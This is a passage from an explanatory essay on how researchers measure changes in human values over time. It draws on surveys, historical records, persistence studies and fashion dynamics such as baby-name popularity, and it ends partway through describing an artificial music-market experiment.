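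Together, the two parts predict that a country's values will change long after it becomes rich, as people who grew up in security replace those who did not. Hard times may make everyone give security more priority for a while, but the differences between generations should remain. It would count against the theory if generations that grew up in very different conditions had the same priorities at the same age. The theory also cannot explain most of the change in American views of same-sex relations, because more than half of that change happened within generations that had already grown up.

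The economist Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and the political scientist Christian Welzel tested the theory in 2018 using two large international surveys. According to *Do cultures change?*, a summary of their work, they compared five groups of people born in successive twenty-year periods between 1900 and 2000. Later generations were more individualist and gave more weight to enjoying life than to duty. Economic development and generational shifts explained about half of the change. Countries mostly kept their relative positions, much as Ruth, Tom and Lena did when security became more important to all three.

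This pattern fits the theory, but age could explain some of it. The first of these international surveys took place in 1981, when everyone born before 1920 was already over 60. People born after 1980 had only been interviewed as young adults or in early middle age. If people become more dutiful as they age, the oldest generation would look more dutiful than the youngest even if the two had been equally dutiful at 25.

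The former Soviet satellite states are a harder test, because conditions there did not simply improve. According to Mockaitis and colleagues, Beugelsdijk and Welzel found that individualism in these countries rose from the generation born in 1920–39 to the one born in 1960–79, then fell among those born in 1980–99. Many in this youngest group grew up during the economic collapse that followed communism, so their priorities fit the scarcity hypothesis. But they also grew up with new political freedoms, which should have made them more individualist under a simpler theory of modernisation.

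Mockaitis and colleagues found something similar in Lithuania, where they analysed 11,199 answers from six surveys between 2010 and 2020. The youngest generation, born since 1990, came to care more about conservation and less about openness to change, unlike the older generations. The researchers suggest that economic insecurity and mass emigration caused the shift. Unemployment among young Lithuanians had reached 35% in 2010. However, these people were also passing through their twenties, and Germans of about that age came to care more about conservation without a comparable crisis, so age may explain the shift instead. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the values of Lithuanians born in 2000 change in the same way in a more prosperous decade.

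### Countries moving apart

If security shifts values towards self-expression everywhere, countries should become more alike as poorer ones catch up. Jackson and Medvedev tested this with World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For 40 items that appeared in all seven rounds, they measured how far apart countries' average answers were. The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40.

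The largest increases in the spread between countries were mostly on items about personal freedom and obedience. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. People could choose no more than five qualities from a list, though, so some of Pakistan's rise may mean that other qualities became less popular.

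Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020, so the gap grew by half. Hong Kong's latest figure is close to Canada's from twenty years earlier, so Hong Kong may be following the same path more slowly. If so, the gap could eventually close. This explanation doesn't fit Pakistan, where obedience became more popular rather than declining more slowly.

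Jackson and Medvedev's measure can't distinguish between these two kinds of divergence. Suppose ten countries all start at 0.1, and five of them rise to 0.7. The standard deviation grows from 0 to 0.3, but it returns to 0 if the other five follow. Some items have already converged. In 2000, 53% of Canadians and 19% of people in Hong Kong named responsibility as an important quality for children. About twenty years later, the figures were 47% and 52%.

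The divergence has also slowed. For the seven items that diverged fastest, the spread grew mostly in the first five survey rounds and then levelled off. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not become more so in the 2010s. Jackson and Medvedev think divergence weakened gradually rather than stopping at a particular point.

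Their results count against the idea that wealth has the same effect everywhere. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, but in Asia and Africa the link between wealth and distinctiveness was not statistically significant. Inglehart's theory can partly account for this, since adults in a newly rich country mostly grew up when it was poor. But if the grandchildren of the first prosperous generation still put obedience ahead of independence, that defence will no longer work, and the theory will have failed in that country.

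### Views that people hide

Surveys record what people are willing to say, which may differ from what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's wants because of social pressure. If many people do this, the opinions they express can change suddenly while their private opinions stay the same.

Imagine ten villagers who all privately approve of a forbidden practice. Ada and Ben will each admit it once one other person has. The third villager is waiting for two people to speak, the fourth for three, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for all nine others. Nobody speaks, so a pollster finds no support. Then Ada becomes a little braver and speaks first. Ben follows, then the third villager, and soon the pollster finds 100% support, although nobody's view of the practice has changed.

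Concealment was widespread in Lithuania under Soviet rule. Mockaitis and colleagues describe how people kept up national traditions in private while behaving in public as the authorities required. A pollster who compared public statements from 1980 and 1995 might have mistaken the end of this concealment for a major change in Lithuanian values.

Americans may have hidden both approval and disapproval of same-sex relations from interviewers. In 1973, people who saw nothing wrong with them had good reason to keep quiet. More recently, some opponents may have claimed to be supporters. Metro Weekly suggests that the recent decline in approval could be the loss of such "soft" supporters, but offers no data. If many opponents had been hiding their views, approval should have dropped when the General Social Survey let people answer online. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) says the survey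 added web interviews alongside face-to-face ones because of the pandemic. But in the survey's raw counts, "not wrong at all" rose from 57% in 2018 to 61% in 2022. This is weak evidence against widespread hiding, because a real rise in approval could have outweighed a drop caused by greater privacy.

Researchers can test for concealment more directly with a list experiment. They give half of a sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone is asked only how many of the statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without anyone having to admit to it.

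### Questions that come to mean something else

Even honest answers to an unchanged question can mislead if people come to understand it differently. The wording of the General Social Survey's question about same-sex relations has stayed the same since 1973. But a respondent in 1973 might have pictured secret encounters between strangers, and one in 2018 the married couple next door, so in Duncker's terms they may not have been judging the same act.

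According to Kranjac and Wagmiller, Americans also moved from discussing same-sex relations as a matter of religion and morality to discussing them as a matter of civil rights. Someone who had always believed in equal rights could therefore change their answer without changing that value, because they had come to see the question as one about equality. The change in answers could reflect this new application of an old value, or a real change in priorities, with people giving equality more weight relative to tradition. Answers to this one question would look the same in either case.

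Small changes in how pollsters ask can have large effects too. In May 2004, when Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions on gay rights, 42% were in favour. In July, without those questions first, 32% were. If these two polls were joined into one series, support would appear to fall ten points within three months. Wording seems to matter less than question order. In 2006, Gallup asked half of a sample about marriages between "same-sex couples" and the other half about marriages between "homosexuals". Support was 42% with the first wording and 39% with the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

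Asking related questions helps show what an answer covers. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research in which most Americans supported legal rights for same-sex couples but were much less comfortable with those couples showing affection in public. Researchers could likewise ask Australians and Pakistanis what an obedient child does. If Australians now think of a child who never questions an adult, and Pakistanis think of one who helps at home and looks after grandparents, part of the gap between 18% and 49% comes from the different meanings of the word in the two countries.

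## Reading the historical record on family life, beauty and music

Surveys of values go back about a century. To learn what people valued before then, historians study diaries, laws, court records and paintings. Economists and anthropologists also compare living people whose ancestors followed different customs.

These sources mislead in predictable ways. Most surviving writing comes from people with education and leisure. Court records describe cruel parents far more often than ordinary ones. An advice book records what its author wished people would do, and a warning against spoiling children may mean that many parents were spoiling them. Conduct is also hard to interpret because a mother who sent her baby to a wet nurse may have been indifferent, ill or needed at work.

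### Whether parents in the past loved their children

The French historian Philippe Ariès opened the modern debate in 1960 with *Centuries of Childhood*, which claimed that medieval society had no idea of childhood. The encyclopedia article *Child Rearing and Childhood* points out that he meant people had little awareness of what sets children apart from adults, not that parents felt no affection.

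Later historians went further. Lawrence Stone argued in the 1970s that infant mortality, which some estimates put as high as 50%, made attachment to a baby too risky. Folger Shakespeare Library's *How much has parenting actually changed since Shakespeare’s time?* (2017) adds that Stone described a "resigned acceptance of children" and suggested that the period lacked a maternal instinct. Edward Shorter wrote in 1975 that mothers in traditional society were indifferent to the happiness of infants under two.

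The risk Stone had in mind was real. If each baby had an even chance of dying, a couple with six children would lose three on average, and only one such couple in 64 would lose none. But people who hold back from a baby because they fear grief must be capable of becoming attached to it, since otherwise they would have no grief to fear. Stone's explanation therefore fits parents who shared modern feelings but faced a much higher risk of losing a child, and it gives no reason to think they lacked a maternal instinct.

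In her doctoral thesis, *The Forgotten Children*, Pollock (1981) tested the whole account against diaries and autobiographies from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. She concluded that parents and children had affectionate relations in the vast majority of families, and that parents were neither indifferent nor generally cruel. She also read newspaper reports of child abuse from before Britain's 1889 law against cruelty to children, and found that people already condemned such abuse.

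Jean Héroard's diary of the childhood of Louis XIII of France is one of the sources in this dispute. Historians have often used it to show how harshly people treated children. Louis was first whipped at two, on the orders of his father, who said that he himself had benefited from being whipped at that age. But according to Pollock, Lucy Crump drew the opposite conclusion from the same diary in 1929. It also describes Louis running to his father for a hug, and soaking him by turning on the fountains, which the king found funny. Héroard himself thought that adults should teach small children with gentleness and patience. Historians would misjudge this family if they considered only the harshness or only the affection.

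Diaries have their own biases. Only parents who could write kept them, and those who wrote often about their children were probably fonder of them than most parents. A diarist might leave out a beating, or a descendant might cut it when editing the diary. Pollock examined both kinds of censorship, but nobody can fully correct for what people never wrote down. *Child Rearing and Childhood* concludes that the feelings of peasants and labourers must remain largely conjecture. Pollock's evidence also begins around 1500, so it cannot show directly how medieval parents felt.

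Pollock and Ariès disagree less than their followers suggest. In a review of Pollock's book, Leites (1986) explains that Ariès meant that children had no separate world and were not kept from what adults knew and did. A father could therefore love his daughter, know that she was not a small adult, and still let her hear every conversation in the house.

Pollock did find changes. The idea that children are innocent appeared only in the eighteenth century, and parents thought more abstractly about what childhood was and what their role should be. Over the centuries they gave up some control over their children's careers and marriages. But discipline became more severe in the early nineteenth century, so parents did not grow steadily gentler.

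Pollock found that norms and beliefs about raising children changed a good deal while parents' affection for their children lasted. This is good evidence that a final value persisted for four centuries among literate English-speaking families. The evidence for everyone else is much weaker. Pollock's finding is also compatible with change in how parents weighed a child's wishes against obedience, and the surveys of Middletown found a large shift in that balance.

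### Why monogamy spread

Marriage customs have changed far more visibly. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) reports that about 85% of the societies anthropologists have described allow polygyny, in which a man has more than one wife. Polygyny can be uncommon even where it is allowed. Among foragers in tropical Africa, for example, the rate runs from 3 to 20%.

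The other 15% of societies are of two kinds. Some are small groups in harsh environments, where no man is rich enough that a woman would rather be his second wife than another man's only wife. The others include some of the largest and most successful societies of the ancient world, where norms or laws limited the number of spouses. A historian who saw only the marriages might conclude that both kinds held monogamy as an ideal, although the first kind may not have.

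Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in 1953, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963. Henrich and colleagues ask why legal monogamy spread across the world when the growing gap between rich and poor should favour polygyny and the powerful men who would gain most from it often shape the law.

They answer with *cultural group selection*, the idea that competition between societies spreads norms that help a society succeed, as successful societies expand or others copy them. On their account, polygyny leaves poorer men without wives, and men with little prospect of marrying take more risks and commit more crimes. Monogamy gives more men a family to work for, and gives rich husbands a reason to spend on their children instead of on finding another wife. Societies with less crime and more investment then prosper.

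A small amount of polygyny can leave many men without wives. Henrich and colleagues imagine a group of 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry one woman. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third, and the top man a fourth. All 20 women are then married, but eight men (40%) have no wife, even though seven of the 12 husbands have only one.

The evidence that marriage restrains men is fairly strong. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70 and compared each man's married and unmarried years. The men were 35% less likely to commit a crime while married. In China, provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, which let researchers separate the effect of surplus men from other causes of crime. Each rise of 0.01 in the ratio of males to females went with about 3% more property and violent crime.

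But the claim that polygyny produces many unmarried men has not held up well. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, use a demographic model to show that realistic populations often have enough marriageable women for some men to have two wives while every other man has one. The example of 20 men and 20 women rules this out by assuming equal numbers. One reason marriageable women can outnumber men is that husbands are usually older than their wives. The average gap at first marriage is 6.4 years in the highly polygynous countries that Henrich and colleagues list. If the number of births grows by 3% a year, the women reaching marriageable age will outnumber the men 6.4 years older by about 21%, even before accounting for any difference in death rates.

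Gaddy and colleagues looked at more than 84 million census records from 30 countries. According to Santa Fe Institute's *Does polygyny really exclude vast swaths of men from marriage* (2025), areas with more polygyny had fewer unmarried men in nearly half of the censuses and more unmarried men in less than 10%. The researchers suggest that everyone in places with a lot of polygyny faces strong pressure to marry.

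Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, objects to the earlier measure of polygyny, the share of husbands with more than one wife. That measure treats a man with two wives the same as a man with five, and census-takers can miss wives who live in separate dwellings. Deng instead divided the number of married women by the number of married men. By this measure, young men in more polygynous areas were more likely to be unmarried. The difference was largest at ages 20 to 24 and close to zero by the forties. If Deng is right, polygyny delays marriage for men without preventing it. The delay could still raise crime, since young men commit a large share of it, but by less than if polygyny permanently kept men from marrying.

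Monogamy spread as a norm, and Henrich and colleagues distinguish marriage norms from the psychology of attraction, jealousy and attachment. They think this psychology evolved much earlier, and it still leads to adultery and divorce where the law allows only one spouse. They also point out that people come to find the norms they grew up with rewarding to follow. A rule that spread because it made societies richer could therefore become a final value, one that later generations hold for its own sake, while still being fairly new.

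### The medieval Church and cousin marriage

Under a related theory, values changed as well as norms. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue that the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, made Europeans more independent by breaking up their clans. It banned marriage between cousins, and had extended the ban to sixth cousins by early in the second millennium. It also opposed arranged marriages, polygyny, legal adoption and remarriage. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small households with weak ties to wider kin.

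The psychological part of the argument is that people adapt to the families they grow up in. Loyalty, obedience to elders and wariness of outsiders help someone who depends on a clan, while independence and impartiality are more useful to someone who must find a spouse, partners and customers among strangers. A shift from relying on a clan to dealing with strangers would therefore move people from conformity and tradition towards self-direction on Schwartz's circle, changing how they rank their values.

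Schulz and colleagues measured how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Western Church before 1500, allowing for later migration. They found a correlation of 0.63 between this exposure and a scale built from 17 measures, including attitudes to obedience, trust in strangers, blood donation and diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York. Countries with longer exposure were also less likely to have kept cousin marriage.

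Countries differ in many ways, so such a correlation could have many causes. A stricter test compares people who live in the same European country but whose mothers came from different countries. The estimates below show, in standard deviations, how their answers differed for every five centuries that the mother's country had spent under each Church. The Eastern Church is the branch that became the Orthodox Church.

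| Outcome | Western Church | Eastern Church |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism and independence | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Conformity and obedience | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Trust in most people | +0.10 | +0.13 |

These differences are small. Two groups whose averages differ by 0.12 standard deviations overlap by about 95%. The differences also fit the theory less well than the comparison between countries does. The Eastern Church never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, so Schulz and colleagues expected the Eastern Church to have a similar but substantially weaker effect. Among the children of immigrants, the estimates for the Eastern Church are at least as large as those for the Western Church on all three outcomes, though imprecise. A general influence of Christianity, or of something else the two regions share, would fit this part of the evidence as well as a ban on cousin marriage would.

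Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the causal chain with a decisive historical experiment. Communities that were already moving away from clans may have accepted the Church's rules more readily, in which case the change in values would have come first. However, the pattern holds when they adjust for many other possible causes, such as geography, religion and income.

None of this makes the newer ranking better. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, says in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that looser kinship has drawbacks as well as benefits, because a close family provides a financial safety net. Someone who stops obeying their elders may, for example, lose the help of cousins who would have paid their rent.

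### One measure of beauty over 2,500 years

One claim that ideals of beauty are stable can be tested with measurements. Singh (1993), in *Adaptive Significance of Female Physical Attractiveness*, argued that men find a low waist-to-hip ratio (waist circumference divided by hip circumference) attractive in women because it is a sign of youth, health and fertility. If evolution produced this preference, it should change little from one generation to the next. Singh reported that the ratios of Miss America winners and *Playboy* models had changed only slightly in 30 to 60 years.

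Many later writers repeated this finding and described the waist-to-hip ratio as remarkably consistent. *Seven Tenths Incorrect* (Freese and Meland, 2006) re-examined the measurements of the same models and pageant winners and concluded that these reports were false. *Shapely centrefolds?* (Voracek and Fisher, 2002) extended the series of *Playboy* models to 2001 and found that hips had become smaller and the average ratio slightly higher.

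Averages had hidden much of the variety in waist-to-hip ratios. Singh reported a range of 0.68 to 0.71, but the measurements of individual models and pageant winners between 1921 and 2014 run from 0.53 to 0.84. An editor who chose women with such different figures was not selecting closely for one ratio.

A century is also short for testing a claim about evolution. Bovet and Raymond (2015), in *Preferred Women’s Waist-to-Hip Ratio Variation over the Last 2,500 Years*, collected 216 Western paintings and sculptures of at least partly naked women. Of these, 150 showed figures famous for beauty, such as Venus or Psyche, and 66 showed Eve or Susanna, who are not specifically famous for their beauty. Comparing the two groups matters because an artist may not have wanted to paint an ideal body. The figures famous for beauty had slightly lower waist-to-hip ratios, by about 0.014.

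A painted waist can't be measured directly, so Bovet and Raymond asked volunteers online to match each figure to one of 12 drawings, which combined three body weights with four waist-to-hip ratios. They kept the answers of 1,437 people, about 75 for each work. Any two volunteers agreed rather poorly, with a score of 0.26 where 1 would be perfect agreement, but averaging 75 independent judgements of that quality gives a reliability of roughly 0.96. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everybody makes, such as seeing a seated woman as thicker in the waist. Bovet and Raymond corrected for posture, and they also measured 13 real statues and found that the volunteers overestimated the ratio by about 8%.

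The ideal stayed at about 0.74 from 500 BCE to 400 CE. For the thousand years after that there is almost no evidence, because the Christian Church banned nudes. From the fifteenth century onwards, Bovet and Raymond's best estimate is

ratio = 0.99 − 0.015 × T

where T is the date in centuries, so that 1500 is 15. The ideal therefore fell from about 0.77 in 1500 to 0.69 in 2014. For a woman with hips of 95 centimetres, that means a waist about 7 centimetres smaller. The fall is more than five times the difference between Venus and Eve, and most of it came long before fashion magazines.

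The last part of this line joins volunteers' estimates from artworks to the recorded measurements of *Playboy* models and pageant winners. An error in correcting the estimates would create a false jump where the two sets of data meet, but the artworks alone also show a fall after 1400. A more serious limitation is that the artists and their patrons were a small and mostly wealthy group, and we don't know what poorer people of the time found attractive.

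Whether the claim holds depends on how precisely it is stated. Nearly all of the artworks have waist-to-hip ratios between 0.65 and 0.80, close to the normal range for Western women, so the artists consistently admired a waist clearly narrower than the hips. The artworks don't refute a claim limited to that preference, but such a claim would hold through almost any change in taste short of a preference for unusual bodies. Singh's claim attracted attention because it was more exact.

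### Songs everywhere, harmony only in some places

Similarly, people share the practice of making music but differ in the music they prefer. *Universality and Diversity in Human Song*, published in 2019 by the psychologist Samuel Mehr and colleagues, draws on about 5,000 descriptions of singing in 60 societies and on field recordings from many more. They found song in every society they studied, and people in very different places sang to soothe infants, to dance, to heal and to express love. Songs varied more within societies than between them. Listeners could often guess from an unfamiliar recording what the song was for.

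Western listeners usually find some combinations of notes pleasant (consonant) and others harsh (dissonant). Philosophers and scientists since the ancient Greeks have suspected that this follows from the nature of sound or of hearing. In a narrower test, reported in *Indifference to Dissonance in Native Amazonians* (2016), Josh McDermott and colleagues played both kinds of chord to the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon whose own music does not use harmony. The Tsimane' rated the two as equally pleasant, while Americans clearly preferred the consonant ones.

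The Tsimane' had understood the task, since they could hear the difference between the chords and shared other reactions with the Americans, such as preferring laughter to gasps. Bolivians in towns, who hear more Western music, preferred consonance, though less strongly than Americans did. So people probably learn to enjoy consonant chords, at least in part, though even those without this preference sing their babies to sleep.

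Both studies compare living people, so neither could detect a musical value that everybody once held and later lost. But they do give a reason to be cautious when interpreting old music. If a composer in 1600 avoided certain chords, the reason may have been local musical training that had little to do with human hearing in general.

### Attitudes that lasted for centuries

Some specific attitudes have outlasted the institutions that produced them. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, examines an older idea that the plough made farming men's work because ploughing takes strength and is hard to combine with minding small children. People whose ancestors farmed with ploughs are less likely today to think that women should have equal access to jobs, and women with such ancestors are less likely to work outside the home. The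 same pattern appears among the children of immigrants who grew up in Europe or the United States, away from the land their ancestors farmed.

In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found evidence that hatred of Jews persisted in some German towns for nearly six centuries. When the Black Death reached Germany in the 1340s, people in many towns, but not all, accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. The towns where these massacres took place were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and gave the Nazi Party more votes in 1928. Many of these towns had expelled their Jews in between, so the hatred seems to have survived where few people had ever met a Jew. The link was weaker in towns with a history of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly.

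In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Giuliano and Nunn proposed a reason why traditions last longer in some places than in others. A custom that worked for one's grandparents is a good guide only if life still resembles theirs. They therefore predicted that people would hold less tightly to tradition where the climate had varied greatly from one generation to the next. Descendants of people from such places do consider tradition less important today, and have kept fewer of their ancestors' customs.

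An attitude can therefore last for centuries without being universal, since people in a neighbouring town may never have shared it. Its survival also does not show that it is good or that it met some lasting need, as hatred of Jews did not benefit towns where no Jews lived. Parents and neighbours can pass on an attitude just because nothing interrupts them. Anyone who wants to count parental affection as a deep value, but not medieval hatreds, needs a test other than age.

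A correlation across six centuries means that knowing a town's past improves a guess about its later conduct. But many towns broke the pattern, and the correlation does not show that most people in a town held the same view throughout.

### Why persistence studies may overstate the past

The main statistical objection is Galton's problem again. Neighbouring towns resemble one another in soil, trade, religion and politics, so they are not independent observations. If a study covers 100 towns in ten clusters, and the towns within each cluster are practically identical, it effectively has ten observations. The true standard error is then about three times the one calculated from 100 towns. An effect that looked four times its standard error would be only about 1.3 times the true one, and chance could easily produce an effect of that size.

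The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many well-known findings have this weakness. When he replaced the historical variables with artificial random patterns in which nearby places had similar values, the patterns often seemed to explain modern outcomes about as well as the real history did. To address this problem, Schulz and colleagues recalculated their standard errors to allow for distance and shared ancestry, and they report that their results generally held. Such corrections help, but researchers must still decide how quickly the resemblance between places declines with distance.

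Even a sound correlation doesn't show what happened in the centuries in between. Farming with ploughs may have shaped wages, inheritance and schooling, and any of these could have kept women at home after the original reason had gone. Each generation may then have responded to its own circumstances rather than inheriting an attitude from the first farmers. Comparing children of immigrants who live in the same country reduces this problem, but their parents may still differ in income or education.

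Evidence from the centuries in between would help to separate these explanations. If people in German towns handed down their hatred, then it should appear more often in sermons, plays and local laws from 1500 or 1700 in the towns that had medieval massacres. If those records show no difference, then something else about the towns, such as their economy or politics, probably produced violence on both occasions.

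## Telling fashion from lasting change

Historians can show that people came to admire narrower waists or more independent children, but a rise in popularity looks much the same whether people have found something better or are only following one another. Baby names, for example, rise and fall in popularity, though few people would say the new names are better than the old ones. In the 1900s, Mildred was the ninth most popular name for American girls. By the 1990s it had fallen out of the top 1,000, and Ashley, which had not been on that list before the 1950s, ranked first.

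*Fashion* means change driven by copying, novelty or status, with no lasting gain by the standard people claim to apply. The definition excludes changes that bring lasting gain because people copy good ideas too. Someone may start boiling drinking water because the neighbours do, but if fewer children fall ill as a result, the change isn't a fashion.

### Why things catch on

A practice can spread because it works better, because people copy one another at random, because they like what is new or rare, or because they imitate people they admire. These causes often act together, but each produces a distinct pattern of change.

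| Cause | Popularity over time | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Rises and stays high | Separate communities adopt it, and so do people who choose alone |
| Random copying | Wanders up and down, less in large populations | Separate communities end up with different favourites |
| Taste for the novel or rare | Rises at first, then falls | Growth depends on how new or how common the thing is |
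| Imitation of high-status people | Rises, then falls once it sets nobody apart | Prominent people adopt it first and drop it first |

Researchers can rarely distinguish a taste for rarity from a concern with status using popularity figures alone, just as Anna's coat purchases could not show which want was behind them. They also need to know who adopted a style and when.

### How far chance can carry a name

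Random copying is a useful assumption to test first because it requires no theory of people's tastes. In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, Hahn and Bentley (2003) simulated a population in which each newborn gets the name of a random baby from the previous round, except for a small fraction who get a new name.

Suppose a name has a share *p* in a population of *N* babies, and leave new names aside. Each of the next *N* babies then has a probability *p* of getting it, so the name's share in the next round varies around *p* with

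variance = p(1 − p)/N

Pollsters use the same formula for the sampling error of a survey of *N* people. A poll's sampling error doesn't change people's actual opinions, but in random copying each round starts from the previous round's result, including its error.

With 1,000 babies and a share of 10%, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.00009. The standard deviation is the square root of that, or about 0.95 percentage points, so in most rounds the name's share will end up between 9% and 11%. Chance would produce a jump to 13% or more about once in 750 rounds, so a researcher who saw one would have good reason to look for another cause.

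Two things could make that researcher overconfident. Chance changes accumulate, so after ten rounds the standard deviation is about 3 points, and a name that started at 10% has reached 13% roughly one time in six. Researchers also tend to notice the most striking case among many. If 500 towns copied names separately, at least one would have a jump of this size in about half of all rounds.

In a large population, chance changes a name's popularity very slowly. About 1.8 million girls were born each year in the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. If their parents had all copied names at random, a name given to 1 girl in 10,000 would typically still have been given to between 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000 forty years later. Changes that small could not have made Ashley the most popular girls' name. Chance could work faster if everyone copied the same few families, but then it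 would matter a great deal who those families were.

### What names and dogs show

Hahn and Bentley nevertheless found that a model of random copying fitted American names very well. Their simulation closely reproduced the distribution of popularity among the 1,000 most common names in different decades of the twentieth century, in which a few names were very common and a great many were rare. The model also predicts that names of the same age will grow further apart in popularity. This happened over the century to 99 boys' names that were new to the list in the 1910s, while their average popularity stayed about level.

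This success is weaker evidence for random copying than it seems, because other processes can produce the same spread of common and rare names. *You Name It* (2012), by Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, reports that the overall distribution of names resembles the result of pure chance, even though predictable forces almost entirely govern how each name rises and falls. Popularity at a single point in time can therefore be consistent with random copying even when the changes that led to it are not.

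*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used the names of 245 million Americans, recorded year by year from 1935, to estimate how fast names at each level of popularity tended to grow. Names given to about 1 baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while those given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6% a year. Under random copying, no level of popularity should have an advantage, so Newberry and Plotkin could confidently reject it. They found similar patterns in France, Norway and the Netherlands. In all four countries, names tended to stop growing when they reached a popularity somewhere between 8 and 32 births per 10,000.

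Rarity gives a name a small advantage. At 1.4% a year, a name takes about 50 years to double its share, so rarity alone can't explain Ashley's rise either. The 1.4% is an average over thousands of rare names, most of which never became common, so some other factor must determine which ones do.

Some names also seem to have an advantage that doesn't depend on fashion. Newberry and Plotkin found that biblical names grew faster than other names at every level of popularity. Biblical names make up nearly 40% of the most common names but only 2% of the rarest. Parents still turn away from biblical names that become very common, so a name can have lasting appeal and still go in and out of fashion.

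Dog breeds show more clearly how novelty differs from rarity. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that random copying could explain the spread of popularity among American breeds, apart from large changes in a few of them. Newberry and Plotkin studied registrations of more than 50 million purebred dogs between 1926 and 2005 and found that the rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average. But breeds such as the Rottweiler went through booms and busts, growing at one time and shrinking at another when they were equally common, so rarity can't account for the difference.

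Newberry and Plotkin then simulated buyers who like each new breed slightly more than the one before. The simulation produced booms and busts similar to those in the registrations when the appeal of the newest breeds rose by about 1% a year. A breed in this model declines without getting any worse, because buyers keep finding newer ones. The match makes a taste for novelty a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers chose the settings to fit the registrations. They also point out that many motives can produce the same average advantage for rare things.

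### Long swings in dress

To look for fashion cycles, the anthropologists Jane Richardson and Alfred Kroeber measured features of women's evening dresses, such as skirt length and width, in paintings and fashion plates. *Three Centuries of Women's Dress Fashions* (1940) reports that most of these measurements took about fifty years to go from one extreme to the other and another fifty to return. We would not expect such a regular swing if styles spread on merit or by random copying. But three centuries allow only about three full cycles, so the evidence for this regularity comes from very few repetitions.

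The sociologist Stanley Lieberson explained in *A Matter of Taste* (2000) how a fashion can keep going in one direction for so long. When skirts are getting wider, people who want to look up to date can't go back to last year's width, because they would look as if they had failed to keep up. They can only go a little wider, until skirts can't get any wider. By then, narrow skirts have been out of fashion long enough to look new again.

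Lieberson also doubted that outside events, such as the success of a film star, explain as much of the change in names as people suppose. *Exposure to foreign media and changes in cultural traits* (Disdier, Head and Mayer, 2006) supports this doubt with 47 years of French birth records. Names that appeared in films, songs and television shows were about five times more popular than other names, but mostly because writers and performers picked names that would have been popular anyway. When a famous person adopts something just before everyone else does, a researcher could easily conclude that the person started the trend, even if they only anticipated it.

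### Fast rises and fast falls

If people drop a style because it has become a fad, styles that spread quickly should also disappear quickly. Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes*, found this pattern in over a century of first names in France and the United States. They also surveyed expecting parents, who were more hesitant about names that had recently risen sharply in popularity. The survey covered 661 parents and 30 names, according to National Geographic's *Baby names suggest that cultural trends are abandoned more readily*. Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement (2023), in *Preventing Cultural Tastes from Losing Popularity*, report the same pattern for clothing brands.

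Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, replied that older models of diffusion already predict this symmetry. In those models, a new thing spreads like an infection until it runs out of people who might adopt it, so the faster it spreads, the sooner it stops. Berger and Le Mens answered that this assumption doesn't suit names, because new parents choose every year and a popular name therefore has no fixed pool of adopters to use up. However, Kessler and colleagues get equally fast rises and falls from another infection-like model that includes memory and delay. We therefore can't tell from the symmetry in birth records why parents abandon a name. The survey is better evidence that fads put some parents off, because it recorded their reluctance directly.

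Parents who want a rare name can also make it less rare by choosing it. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice* describes how a rare name in Britain loses its appeal as more parents choose it and it becomes familiar. Variants such as Rebekah and Ashleigh became more popular after the more common Rebecca and Ashley did. Like Anna, these parents may have wanted something distinctive all along.

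### Eight versions of one music market

History happens only once, so it is hard to tell how much of something's popularity comes from merit and how much from copying. When a song becomes a hit, nobody can know whether it would have succeeded with a different first hundred listeners. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once.

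They invited 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded, so their choices gave a measure of each song's quality. The rest could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

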